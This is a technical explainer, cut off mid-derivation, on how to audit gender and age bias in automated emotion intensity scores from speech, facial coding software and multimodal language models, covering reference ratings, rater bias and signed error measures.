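# Gender and age bias in automated emotion intensity scores from speech and video

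## What an emotion intensity score is and when it is biased

An emotion intensity score is a number that software assigns to a recording to measure how strongly the person in it expresses emotion. Political scientists compute such scores for parliamentary speeches, and employers have used related software on video job interviews. The scores can be biased by gender. Suppose a man and a woman each speak in the Canadian House of Commons, and human raters judge the two speeches equally intense, at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts video, would on average give the man about 0.44 and the woman about 0.47. These figures are based on errors that Licht (2026) measured on a test set of 314 speech segments in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*. The model's scores were on average 0.061 below the human average for men and 0.030 below it for women.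 The difference of 0.031 is a quarter of a point on the nine-point scale that Licht used. It hardly matters for a single speech, but averaging over thousands of speeches reduces random errors without reducing this difference.

### What the number measures

The score in this example is a rating of arousal, which is how activated or calm an expression is, whether pleasant or unpleasant. A victory speech and a furious denunciation can be equally high in arousal but differ in valence, which runs from negative to positive. Speech researchers usually treat arousal as the measure of emotional intensity. Many also rate dominance, which *iMiGUE-Speech* (2026) describes as the perceived sense of control or power.

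Arousal is conveyed by a speaker's delivery much more than by the words. Cochrane and colleagues, who published the ratings of the Canadian speeches in 2022, had one group of coders read transcripts and another watch the videos. Licht reports that the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.71 for valence but only 0.12 for arousal. A system that scores arousal therefore has to use the voice and face, which also contain cues to the speaker's gender and age.

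The Facial Action Coding System, a manual by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, breaks facial expressions down into action units, each a visible muscle movement. Unit 12 pulls the lip corners up and unit 6 raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes. Together they make the standard happy expression. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) defines anger as a lowered brow (unit 4) with raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips. Action units describe only movement, so linking them to an emotion requires a separate rule or model.

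An intensity score may also reflect the emotion a person feels, the emotion they express or the emotion others perceive, and these can differ. A job candidate may feel strong fear, show little of it and strike the interviewer as calm. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a chain of communication. A sender turns an inner state into behaviour, the behaviour passes through a channel such as a video recording, and a receiver interprets it. Each link can distort the message, and people differ in how they express emotion and how they interpret it. A system can therefore be accurate about felt, expressed or perceived emotion and wrong about the other two.

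Most systems learn to predict perceived emotion, because that is what most datasets label. Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2021), in *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases*, found 61 datasets that reported where their labels came from. Of these, 47 used only outside annotators, 7 used only people's ratings of themselves, and 7 used both. MuSE, a set of recordings of 28 students described in *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023), is one of the exceptions with both kinds of label. MSP-Podcast, which *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) calls the largest speech emotion dataset, is more typical. At least five workers rate each podcast clip from 1 to 7 for arousal and for valence, and their average becomes the label. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes the dataset's emotion labels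 as perceived emotion. A model trained on such labels predicts how a small panel of strangers would rate a clip. Auditors normally use the same kind of panel average as the reference score, with which they compare the system's score.

### Three kinds of scorer

Speech regression models take in audio and return numbers on a continuous scale. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023) released a typical one in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*. The raw waveform enters a network that other researchers had already trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. The network converts the sound into a sequence of features, averages them over the clip and passes the average through two further layers, which return scores for arousal, dominance and valence between 0 and 1. Wagner and colleagues tuned the model on 62 hours of MSP-Podcast, after rescaling its ratings from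 1–7 to 0–1. The model learns to use whichever properties of the voice help reproduce the raters' averages, without anyone specifying them.

Facial coding software takes a photograph or video frames and returns the strength of each action unit, often with a score for each emotion. A second model can combine the action units into one overall rating. *Using computer-vision and machine learning to automate facial coding* trained such a model to predict human ratings of positive and negative affect, and found that units 12, 6 and 25 (parted lips) mattered most for positive intensity.

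Scores for individual emotions need careful interpretation because many come from classifiers. A classifier that sorts faces into "angry" and "not angry" returns a confidence, say 0.95, which measures the evidence that the face is angry. A slight but unmistakable scowl and open rage can therefore both score 0.95. Chen and Joo, testing a happiness classifier, set aside a few faces that were so easy to classify that they had scored above 0.99999 or below 0.00001. Scores that close to 1 have almost no room left to distinguish a smile from a broad grin. The same confidence also doesn't mean the same strength for different emotions. *Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions* tested the facial coding package FACET on expressions at 31 levels between neutral and full strength. The software's evidence for happiness rose above the neutral baseline at 13% of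 full strength, while its evidence for sadness did so only at 37%.

Researchers still use confidence as a measure of intensity, partly because intensity labels are hard to get. *Dynamics of facial actions for assessing smile genuineness* measured a smile's strength by its distance from a classifier's decision boundary, but acknowledged that models trained on graded labels had reportedly worked better. *Recognition of Emotion Intensities Using Machine Learning Algorithms* argues that this distance does not necessarily reflect how strong an expression is. Using confidence this way is defensible for tracking one person's smile as it rises and fades. It is much riskier for comparing a woman with a man, because confidence can also depend on how often the training set paired women's faces with that label.

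Prompted multimodal language models take in audio, images or video along with text, and need no training for the particular task. The researcher writes an instruction that defines arousal and sets a scale, attaches the clip and asks for a number. Before the model produces that number, it computes a probability for every token (a word, word piece or digit) in its vocabulary. Licht uses those probabilities to read off a finer rating than the single digit the model would print:

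$$s = \frac{1}{p_S}\sum_{k \in S} k \cdot \Pr(k)$$

$S$ is the set of scale points and $p_S$ is their total probability, so dividing by $p_S$ excludes the probability assigned to other tokens. Suppose the points 1 to 5 have probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.15. Then $p_S = 1$, and the weighted rating is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.75 + 1.60 + 0.75 = 3.45. The printed answer would be 4, the most likely digit. If 0.05 of the probability moves from 4 to 3, the weighted rating drops to 3.40 but the printed answer stays at 4. Differences between groups can be about this small, which is one reason to prefer the weighted rating.

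The weighted rating has practical limits. Google's interface returned probabilities for only the 19 most likely tokens, and Licht assigned zero probability to any scale point missing from that list. Models that reason at length before answering also tend to put nearly all the probability on one digit, which makes the weighted rating close to a whole number.

### The offset

For any of these systems, the score of recording $i$ can serve as the sum of three parts:

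$$\text{score}_i = \text{true level}_i + \text{offset}_{g(i)} + \text{random error}_i$$

The true level is the strength of whatever the system is meant to measure, usually the perceived expression. The offset is a constant for the person's group $g$. The random error averages to zero within each group, so over many recordings of men, the average difference between score and true level is the men's offset. The same holds for women, people over 65 or any other group.

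The part of this offset that differs between groups is the bias. Booth and colleagues take this definition from educational testing, where bias means systematic error that affects groups differently. A system that scores everyone 0.05 too low is inaccurate, but it doesn't distort comparisons between groups. Psychometricians call the opposite of bias measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same true level get the same expected score whatever their group.

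Nobody observes the true level directly, so auditors use the reference score instead. The mean prediction error (MPE) is the average of system score minus reference score. In the parliamentary example, it is −0.061 for men and −0.030 for women. The gap in mean error is the women's MPE minus the men's, or +0.031. How well this gap estimates the difference between the two offsets depends on how well the reference score approximates the true level, and raters can have an offset of their own. Treating the system's offset as constant is also a simplification, because it may depend on the emotion, its strength or the quality of the recording.

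Because the score is a sum, the difference between women's and men's average scores equals the real difference in expression plus the difference in offsets. You therefore can't tell from a vendor's chart of average scores by gender alone whether the system is biased. Booth and colleagues give the example of height, where a measure that finds men taller than women on average is not biased, because men are taller on average. A biased system can also produce equal averages, for example if women in some sample really express 0.03 more arousal than men and the system's offset is 0.03 higher for men.

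Unequal accuracy is a separate problem, although Booth and colleagues would count it as bias as well. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026), for instance, compares how well speech language models recognise women's and men's emotions, and finds that a model may narrow the gender gap in one language and widen it in another. Such a result leaves open whether anybody's scores run high or low. Wagner and colleagues, noting that regression has no clear definition of fairness, took the difference between women and men in the concordance correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between scores and reference scores:

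$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,\sigma_s\,\sigma_y\,\rho}{(\bar{s} - \bar{y})^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

In this formula, $s$ is the score and $y$ the reference score, $\rho$ is the correlation between them, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages. The offset enters as $(\bar{s} - \bar{y})^2$, so its sign is lost. For example, a system could have a correlation of 0.7 and standard deviations of 0.2 for both groups, but score men 0.1 too low and women 0.1 too high on average. Its coefficient would be 0.62 for both groups, which indicates no bias, even though it scores women an average of 0.2 higher than equally expressive men.

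### How gender and age enter a score

Gender and age bias can enter a score through the signal, the training data and the human labels. Voices differ in pitch and change with age, and faces differ in shape and develop wrinkles, so a system can score a lasting trait as if it were a passing expression. The training data may include few people from some group, or may show one group mostly with certain emotions. Human raters may also judge the same expression differently on a woman and on a man, and a model trained on their ratings will reproduce that difference.

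Saakyan and colleagues surveyed 130 emotion datasets published between 1996 and 2020, of which 55 held audio, 48 images or silent video, and 27 both. Gender was largely balanced. Among the 94 datasets that reported numbers of women and men, the typical share of men did not differ significantly from one half. Age was covered much less well. Only 49 datasets gave an age range, which on average ran from about 20 to 45. Ethnic background was also poorly covered. Only 53 datasets reported anything about it, and where White people were included, they were usually the majority. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, cite another count, in which 5 of 92 datasets included people over 65. With so little data on older people, developers can hardly train a system for them, and auditors who want to estimate an age offset may have to collect new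 recordings first.

A face dataset can be balanced by gender overall but unbalanced within individual emotion labels. *Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain et al., 2024) examined part of AffectNet, a collection of several hundred thousand face photographs from the web. Women make up 50.5% of the faces in that part, but 60% of those labeled "happy" and 28% of those labeled "angry". *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (Dominguez-Catena et al., 2022) found a similar pattern in FER+, another face dataset, where women make up 50.1% of all faces but 36% of those labeled "angry".

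The 2024 study then tested which kind of imbalance causes the bias. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues trained one type of network on many deliberately skewed versions of AffectNet and compared recall, the share of faces with a given label that the network identifies correctly. Removing all women from the training set left women's recall only 6 points below men's, averaged over the emotions. When the researchers removed women from the "angry" category alone and kept every other category balanced, recall for angry women fell 44 points below recall for angry men. They attribute this to the skewed category making apparent gender a useful clue to the label, which a uniform shortage of women does not do. Recall measures accuracy, so the experiment does not directly show an offset. But a network that has learned to avoid the label "angry" for women's faces will presumably also return lower "angry"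 confidences for them, which makes women's scores too low when those confidences are read as intensity. Balancing every category would not remove the other two sources of bias, the resemblance between high voices and excited ones and the effect of raters' habits on the labels.

These counts all depend on how gender was recorded. Every dataset in the survey by Saakyan and colleagues that reported gender used two categories, so audits built on such data cannot measure bias against people who fit neither. Often someone other than the person recorded assigned the label. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) note in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* that the large majority of facial expression datasets do not collect their subjects' demographics. The AffectNet percentages come from a second model, FairFace, which predicts gender from the photograph and is right in 92% to 98% of cases.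 For one dataset of film reviews, Wagner and colleagues labelled the speakers' gender themselves.

Random errors in assigning gender shrink the measured gap. With equal numbers of women and men, misclassifying a random 5% of each group reduces a true gap of 0.031 to a measured gap of about 0.028. In practice, errors are probably more common among people who look or sound less typical of their gender, and an emotion scorer may score those people differently too.

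## Choosing a reference to compare the scores with

An audit needs a reference score because average scores alone can't separate bias from a real difference in expression, but the reference can have a gender offset of its own. Let $a_w$ and $a_m$ be the system's offsets for women and men, and $b_w$ and $b_m$ the reference's offsets. Subtracting the reference from the score cancels the true level and leaves

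$$\text{gap in mean error} = (a_w - a_m) - (b_w - b_m)$$

Comparing a system's scores with human ratings measures the system's bias minus the raters' bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap of +0.031 on the Canadian speeches equals the model's bias only if the raters had no gender bias. If they rated women 0.02 too high relative to men, the model's bias is 0.051, and if they rated women 0.031 too low, it is zero. A system that copied its raters perfectly would show no gap, however biased they were. The reference ratings usually come from the same kind of panel as the training labels, so the comparison can miss bias that the system learned from those labels.

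### The gender difference in the RAVDESS ratings

The best-documented example is the set of acted recordings described in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018). Twenty-four professional actors, 12 women and 12 men, spoke two emotionally neutral sentences in eight emotional tones, performing every tone except neutral at both normal and strong intensity. Students then rated the strength of the emotion from 1 to 5, with ten ratings for each clip.

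Licht compared the average ratings of women and men in 624 of these clips, holding the emotion, instructed intensity, sentence and repetition constant. Raters scored the women about 0.055 higher on a 0 to 1 scale, or 0.22 points on the original scale. Raters gave speech clips with sound and picture an average of 3.44 at normal intensity (a group that includes the neutral clips) and 4.01 at strong intensity. The gender difference is almost two fifths as large as the effect of telling an actor to perform strongly.

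The size of the gender difference is uncertain because the clips come from only 12 actors, with 52 clips each. One unusually expressive woman would raise the women's average through all 52 of her clips. Treating the clips as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.038 to 0.072. Clustering by speaker, which allows for the dependence between clips from the same actor, widens the interval to 0.011 to 0.099. Even that is probably a little too narrow, since clustered standard errors tend to be too small with so few speakers.

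Licht gives two possible explanations. The women may have acted more intensely, perhaps because they had learned to display emotion more openly, in which case the raters were right. Or the raters may have overestimated the intensity of the women's expressions. That would fit the numerous studies, cited in *Not Only Top-Down*, in which people tended to see women as more emotional than men. The table gives the consequences for three hypothetical models that score the same clips.

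| Women's average score minus men's | Gap in mean error | Model's bias if the women acted more intensely | Model's bias if the raters over-read the women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.055 | −0.055 | 0 |
| 0.055 | 0 | 0 | +0.055 |
| 0.110 | +0.055 | +0.055 | +0.110 |

The audit passes a model that shows the same 0.055 difference as the raters, although it may have inherited their bias, and fails a model that scores women and men equally, although it may be the only unbiased one of the three. Most of the models Licht tested had a positive gap on top of the raters' difference. They scored both groups below the human ratings, but women by less, so they overstate women's intensity relative to men's under both explanations. If the raters over-read the women, the overstatement is even larger. Licht doesn't pursue a third possibility, that the women may have acted so intensely that the raters still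 under-read them. In that case a positive gap could be partly or wholly correct.

Acoustic measurements of the recordings give conflicting evidence about whether the women or the men acted more intensely. Major and Chatterjee (2026), in *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, measured each clip relative to the same actor's neutral speech. The women had the higher average pitch, which suggests that they acted more intensely, but the men varied their pitch more in most of the strongly acted emotions, which suggests the opposite. Major and Chatterjee add that comparing actors with their own neutral speech may not remove the effects of every anatomical difference between the sexes.

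### How a face's gender and age affect raters

Experiments with controlled faces give better evidence that raters are themselves biased. Mauersberger, Hareli and Hess (2026), in *The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions*, blended angry and sad expressions in steps of 10% and asked people which emotion they saw. The two answers were equally likely at 53% anger for men's faces and 57% for women's. In a second study, participants rated the strength of each emotion. When the blend contained little anger, they rated men angrier and women sadder. The difference in perceived anger shrank as the share of anger rose, and at 100% it reversed slightly, though not reliably. A single constant therefore can't describe these raters' bias. The blends were made from photographs of real people, though, so 50% anger may have meant a stronger scowl on some faces than on others.

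In *The Gender Stereotyping of Emotions*, Plant and colleagues (2000) found that viewers rated women as sadder and less angry than men when the expression was ambiguous. Viewers saw even women's unambiguous anger as a mixture of anger and sadness. Participants also believed that women express most emotions more often than men do, with anger and pride among the exceptions.

Facial structure contributes to the bias along with stereotypes. In *Facial appearance, gender, and emotion expression*, Hess, Adams and Kleck (2004) matched men's and women's faces for features that suggest dominance or friendliness. Raters then saw the women as angrier and the men as happier, the reverse of the stereotype. Consistent with this, measurements in *Age and Gender Differences in Facial Attractiveness, but Not Emotion Resemblance* show that men's neutral faces are closer in shape to angry expressions than women's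 are, and women's are closer to happy ones. Software that analyses face shape can pick up the same resemblance.

The direction of the raters' bias therefore depends on the emotion. The 0.055 difference is in overall intensity, which raters scored higher for women. Their ratings of women's anger may well be too low. If so, a system that scores anger correctly for both women and men would seem to an auditor to exaggerate women's anger.

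The age of the face has a similar effect. *Facial age affects emotional expression decoding* (Fölster, Hess and Werheid, 2014) reviews an experiment in which researchers put identical happy, angry and sad expressions on six young and six older faces. The 65 young raters judged the intended emotion to be weaker, and the other emotions stronger, on the older faces. If such ratings were the reference, a system that measured a smile correctly would seem to score older people's happiness too high.

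In *Through a glass darkly*, raters saw more emotion in older people's neutral faces than in young people's, and the paper concludes that they read some wrinkles and folds as expressions. They also rated the older neutral faces angrier. But *Age and Gender Differences in Facial Attractiveness, but Not Emotion Resemblance* measured facial shape and found that older faces resemble anger less than younger ones do. A system that relies on the positions of facial features may therefore err on older faces in the opposite direction from human raters.

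### Who the raters are

Men and women may also use a rating scale differently. When 100 Mandarin speakers listened to a woman saying everyday words in five emotional tones, men rated the intensity 3.60 out of 5 on average and women 3.50. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but it varied by emotion. Men rated joyful speech higher than women did (3.40 against 3.17) and neutral speech slightly lower (3.04 against 3.14). *Expressions of emotions in minimal face perception stimuli* also found mostly higher ratings from men, for very simple faces.

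An overall difference between male and female raters' scores doesn't bias an audit if the same mix of raters judges everyone, because it shifts the reference equally for women and men. It can bias the audit if the mix differs between women's and men's clips. Suppose male raters score 0.025 higher than female raters on a 0 to 1 scale. If men supply 80% of the ratings for women's clips and 20% of those for men's clips, the reference for women rises by 0.015 relative to men's. Randomly assigning raters prevents this, but the panel's composition still matters if male and female raters respond differently to the speaker's gender. Of the students who rated RAVDESS or took part in its retest, 76% were women, and their average age was under 21.

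Chien and colleagues (2024) found in *Balancing Speaker-Rater Fairness for Gender-Neutral Speech Emotion Recognition* that a speech model made fairer only for speakers showed new bias with respect to raters, and vice versa. Their method adjusts the weight given to each goal during training. An auditor can more simply calculate the gap in mean error twice, once against the male raters' averages and once against the female raters'. If the results differ noticeably, reporting a single figure would hide a disagreement between male and female raters about what counts as equal expression.

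Systems learn raters' habits from their training labels. Chen and Joo tested for this in facial expression datasets by comparing the emotion labels of women and men whose faces showed the same action units. In many of the datasets, the label depended on gender, especially for "happy" and "angry". Standard methods for reducing bias did not fully remove the effect from models trained on those labels. Chen and Joo had more success when they used action units during training to make the model represent faces with similar movements similarly. Their test depends on accurate action units, but in large photo collections these usually come from software that may also be biased.

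### Noise in the ratings

Rater bias is easy to confuse with rater noise, which is ordinary disagreement about a clip. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between clips. For speech in RAVDESS it is only 0.22 for a single rating, but averaging cancels much of the disagreement. With single-rating reliability $r_1$, the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings is

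$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

For ten ratings this gives a reliability of 2.2 / 2.98 = 0.74, which matches the value Livingstone and Russo report. About 26% of the variance in the averages is still noise. Raising the reliability to 0.90 would take about 32 ratings per clip.

Noise lowers the correlation between a system's scores and the reference, because even a perfect system can't predict random disagreement. To correct for this, you divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reference's reliability. Licht's best model on RAVDESS had an observed correlation of 0.715:

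$$\frac{0.715}{\sqrt{0.74}} = \frac{0.715}{0.860} = 0.831$$

The result estimates how well the scores would correlate with ratings from an unlimited number of similar raters. Licht notes that 0.831 exceeds the human reliability of 0.74, but that comparison favours the model, since 0.74 is roughly the correlation to expect between two separate panels of ten raters. The uncorrected correlation of 0.715 is the like-for-like figure, and it is slightly below 0.74.

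The gap in mean error needs no such correction, because noise raises some ratings and lowers others and so averages out within each group. Suppose the average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a reliability of 0.74, and an audit includes 300 clips of each gender. The noise then adds a standard error of only about 0.006 to the gap, and more clips would reduce it further. But adding clips or raters would not reduce a bias of 0.055 that all raters share.

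High reliability doesn't rule out a bias that all the raters share. If every rater adds the same amount to women's scores, the raters still agree with one another, and their intraclass correlation may even rise.

Noise in the ratings can produce a false gap if the auditor compares only clips with equal ratings. If the women in a sample really do express emotion 0.05 more intensely on average, their true level will tend to be higher than the men's even among clips with the same rating, by roughly (1 − 0.74) × 0.05 = 0.013 at a reliability of 0.74. An unbiased system that detects this difference will seem to favour women. Averaging the errors over all clips avoids the problem.

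### Other references

The intensity an actor was told to perform doesn't depend on anyone's perception of the result. If women and men receive identical instructions, you can compare their average scores directly, or check whether the scores rise equally from normal to strong. But "strong" is not a number, so you can't use it to calculate a mean prediction error, and actors may interpret it differently. Livingstone and Russo gave no instructions on how to express an emotion. They also selected takes that the investigators judged to convey the intended emotion and intensity clearly, so human perception did influence the recordings. The instruction is a riskier reference for age. Fölster and colleagues describe a study in which older adults were worse than younger ones at posing expressions muscle by muscle, although their spontaneous expressions were comparable. A system that gave older actors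 lower scores could be measuring a real difference in posing.

In action-unit coding, experts rate facial movements, such as how far the brow has lowered, rather than how angry a person seems, which leaves less room for stereotypes about emotion. The method suits an audit of facial software that reports movements. It does not cover the voice, and coders still have to distinguish a permanent fold from a contracted muscle, which is harder on older faces. Combining action units into one intensity score also requires weights, and weights derived from human ratings can reproduce the raters' bias.

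Self-report is the natural reference for felt emotion, since observers are poor judges of it. When Livingstone and Russo asked raters whether each performer really felt the emotion, the reliability of the judgements was 0.07 for a single rating and 0.42 for the average of ten. But self-reports can't show whether a system scores expressions correctly, because people may hide what they feel, and women and men may use the scale differently.

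Physiological measures such as heart rate and skin conductance don't require a rating scale. They track bodily activation, which also changes with movement, health and age, so they need a resting baseline for each person. Activation can also rise without any visible or audible sign, so a mismatch between a face score and a heart rate may mean only that the person showed little expression.

An auditor can avoid the need for a reference score by using edited recordings. The auditor makes two versions of one expression that differ only in apparent gender or age, then compares the system's scores. Because the true level is the same in both versions, the difference between the scores estimates the system's bias. The same method can test human raters. *Characteristics of healthy Japanese young adults* reports an experiment that applied one model of facial movement to male and female faces. Viewers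 recognised anger better on the male faces and happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise better on the female ones. These results concern accuracy, but they show that the face alone can change a judgement.

It is hard to change only gender. A heavier brow makes a face look both more masculine and angrier. The reversal that Hess, Adams and Kleck found shows how much the results depend on which features the researcher holds constant. Raising a voice's pitch has the same problem, because high pitch is also a sign of arousal. Editing can leave artefacts that affect the scores, too. Since both versions share the same movements, the test can't reveal errors that arise when women and men express an emotion differently.

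### Matching the reference to the purpose

The reference should measure what the score is supposed to measure. If software replaces human coders, the reference should be average ratings from the relevant audience, with men and women on the panel and the same mix of raters for every group. Claims about facial movement should be checked against expert action-unit coding, and claims about feelings against self-report, with physiological measures as a supplement. Edited recordings are the best choice for testing whether apparent gender or age changes the score by itself.

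Rater bias could produce the difference that a study reports between how intensely women and men express emotion, so the study should add a reference with different weaknesses, such as edited recordings. Where that isn't possible, the auditor can recalculate the model's bias for a range of assumed rater biases. For the parliamentary gap of 0.031, if the raters overestimated women's intensity by 0 to 0.055, the model's bias would be 0.031 to 0.086. The model would be unbiased only if the raters had underestimated women's intensity by 0.031.

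## Calculating the difference in error between groups

Once an auditor has chosen a reference, finding the gap in mean error takes only simple arithmetic. The scores and the reference first have to be on the same scale. A value $x$ from a scale that runs from $l$ to $h$ converts to the 0–1 scale as

$$x' = \frac{x - l}{h - l}$$

A rating of 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 2.44 / 4 = 0.61. Dividing by 5 would give 0.69, and would turn the lowest possible rating into 0.2 instead of 0. If an auditor converted only the ratings this way, the system would seem to score the weakest expressions 0.2 too low and the strongest ones correctly. That would create a false gap between groups that differ in how strongly they express emotion. The values $l$ and $h$ have to be the ends of the scale, not the lowest and highest values in the sample. Standardising the scores separately for women and men would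 be worse, because it sets both averages to zero and erases any gap.

The auditor then subtracts the reference $y_i$ from each score $s_i$, keeps the sign, and averages these errors over the $n_g$ recordings of each group:

$$\text{MPE}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}(s_i - y_i)$$

The gap in mean error is the women's MPE minus the men's. If one minister supplies a third of the men's clips, his errors will have a third of the weight in the men's MPE. Averaging each speaker's errors first, then averaging across speakers, gives every speaker equal weight.

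### Why other error measures miss the bias

Suppose four women and four men each record one clip, and the reference scores are the same for both groups. The system scores the women 0.1 too high on average and the men 0.1 too low.

| Reference | Women's score | Error | Men's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.08 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.14 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.06 | 0.46 | −0.14 |
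| 0.70 | 0.82 | +0.12 | 0.62 | −0.08 |
| **Average: 0.50** | **0.60** | **+0.10** | **0.40** | **−0.10** |

The gap in mean error is +0.20, a fifth of the scale. But the correlation between scores and references is 0.98 for both groups, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. The average size of the error, ignoring its sign, is 0.10 for both groups, and the root mean squared error is also 0.10 to two decimals. The MPE for women and men pooled is zero.

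The mean squared error (MSE) hides the direction of the bias because it contains the square of the MPE:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{MPE}^2 + \text{Var}(s - y)$$

Here the variance of the errors is 0.001 in each group, so the MSE is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 for both women and men. Squaring also makes a small bias hard to see. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, a bias of 0.03 raises the root mean squared error only from 0.150 to 0.153. In *Error Parity Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) advise against unsigned errors in most audits because scoring people too high usually has different consequences from scoring them too low.

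Turning the scores into categories doesn't help much. Suppose the auditor calls a clip "high arousal" if its value is at least 0.5. The system then wrongly labels one woman's clip high and one man's clip low, so its accuracy is 75% for both groups. The F1 score combines false alarms and misses into one number for each category. Averaged over "high" and "low", it is 0.73 for both groups, but the score for "high" is 0.13 higher for women and the score for "low" is 0.13 higher for men. Some speech audits, such as *Emo-bias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), average the absolute values of such differences, which again removes their direction.

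In real data, a model's scores can correlate about equally well with human ratings for women and men and still exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Booth and colleagues trained a model to rate 511 students in mock job interviews on video, using their words, voices and facial movements. For hireability, the model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.43 for women and 0.44 for men. But the human raters scored women 0.11 standard deviations higher than men on average, while the model scored them 0.37 higher.

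Booth and colleagues measured the difference in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), which can also be used when a system's output has no unit in common with the ratings, as with a classifier's confidence. As they point out, a smaller spread makes the same raw difference look larger, and the model's predictions ran from about 3 to 6 while the ratings ran from 1 to 7. If the predictions had half the standard deviation of the ratings, the predicted difference of 0.37 would be about 0.19 standard deviations of the ratings. The model would still exaggerate the difference, but by 0.08 instead of 0.26.

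### The concordance correlation coefficient

Researchers who predict arousal and valence commonly report the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), as *United we stand, Divided we fall* (2025) notes. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC falls when scores are too high or too low on average, but it doesn't show which. In the example, it is 0.82 for both groups and would have been 0.98 without the offsets.

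The CCC can also differ between groups when the errors don't. Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square*, show that it depends on the ratio of the mean squared error to the covariance $\sigma_{sy}$ between scores and references:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\text{MSE}}{2\sigma_{sy}}}$$

Suppose the men's clips covered a narrower range of intensity, with a variance of 0.010 instead of 0.025. With the MSE unchanged at 0.011, their CCC would drop from 0.82 to 0.65.

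*Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues, 2023) includes the difference in CCC among its fairness tests for recordings with emotion labels. The system in the example would pass that test. The tests for recordings without labels include how far each group's average score is from the overall average. That test would detect the 0.20 difference here, but only because the women and men in the example are equally expressive. With real recordings, it can't distinguish bias from an actual difference in expressiveness. Derington and colleagues warn that passing the tests doesn't prove a model is fair.

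### How certain the gap is

An estimated gap should be reported with an interval around it. The auditor can use the bootstrap to get one, drawing speakers at random with replacement, recalculating the gap, and repeating this a thousand times or more. The standard deviation of the resulting gaps is the standard error. Speakers are drawn along with all their clips, because clips from the same person resemble one another.

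Licht drew 120 bootstrap samples, then ran a t-test that treated the resampled averages as independent observations. The t statistic from such a test grows with the number of resamples, which the researcher chooses, so it doesn't show whether a gap exceeds chance. For the gap of 0.031 in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores of parliamentary speeches, the t statistic was 19.7. The effect size Licht reports with it implies a standard error of about 0.017 and a 95% interval from about −0.003 to 0.065, so the data for this model are just compatible with a true gap of zero. In a separate check on the RAVDESS clips, Licht found that the significance of the gender differences depended on how the standard errors were calculated, including whether they allowed for clustering.

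Gursoy and Kakadiaris first test whether the groups' errors have the same distribution, and call a system fair if they find no significant difference. Otherwise, they offer a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. An emotion audit should shuffle the labels among speakers, not clips. Calling a system fair because a test finds no significant difference is too lenient for small audits, since with a dozen speakers in each group, a test can easily miss a bias of 0.05. It is safer to set the largest tolerable gap in advance and pass the system only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit.

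### Bias that changes with intensity

A single gap can hide a bias that varies with the strength of the expression. To look for one, the auditor can regress the score on the reference, the group and their product:

$$s_i = \alpha + \beta y_i + \gamma W_i + \delta W_i y_i + e_i$$

$W_i$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. At reference level $y$, the system scores women higher than men by $\gamma + \delta y$. If $\delta$ is zero, the two groups' lines are parallel and $\gamma$ is the constant offset between them. If $\delta$ is positive, women's scores rise faster with intensity than men's.

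*A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)* (Tay, Woo and colleagues) warns that when the lines relating scores to reference values have different slopes for two groups, they can cross, so that the bias cancels out on average. Suppose a system's expected score is $0.05 + 0.9y$ for women and $0.20 + 0.6y$ for men, where $y$ is the reference value. Both groups get 0.50 when the reference is 0.50, but the system scores women 0.09 lower than men at 0.20 and 0.09 higher at 0.80. If each group's clips have an average reference value of 0.50, the gap in mean error is zero, even though the system scores calm women as calmer than equally calm men and agitated women as more agitated than equally agitated men.

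The estimate of $\gamma$ in this example is −0.15 because it measures the bias at a reference score of 0, where there may be no clips. Subtracting the overall average from $y$ before fitting makes $\gamma$ the bias at average intensity. Tay and colleagues also describe comparing groups within bands of similar reference scores, which makes a crossing easy to see but requires many clips in every band.

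### False intercept differences from noisy references

The regression compares people with equal ratings, so noise in the ratings can create a false difference between groups whose true averages differ. If $r$ is the reliability of the ratings within a group and $\mu_g$ is the group's true average, the expected true level at rating $y$ is

$$r\,y + (1 - r)\,\mu_g$$

At the same rating, the expected true levels of two groups differ by $(1 - r)$ times the difference between their true averages, so a perfect system's scores will differ by the same amount.

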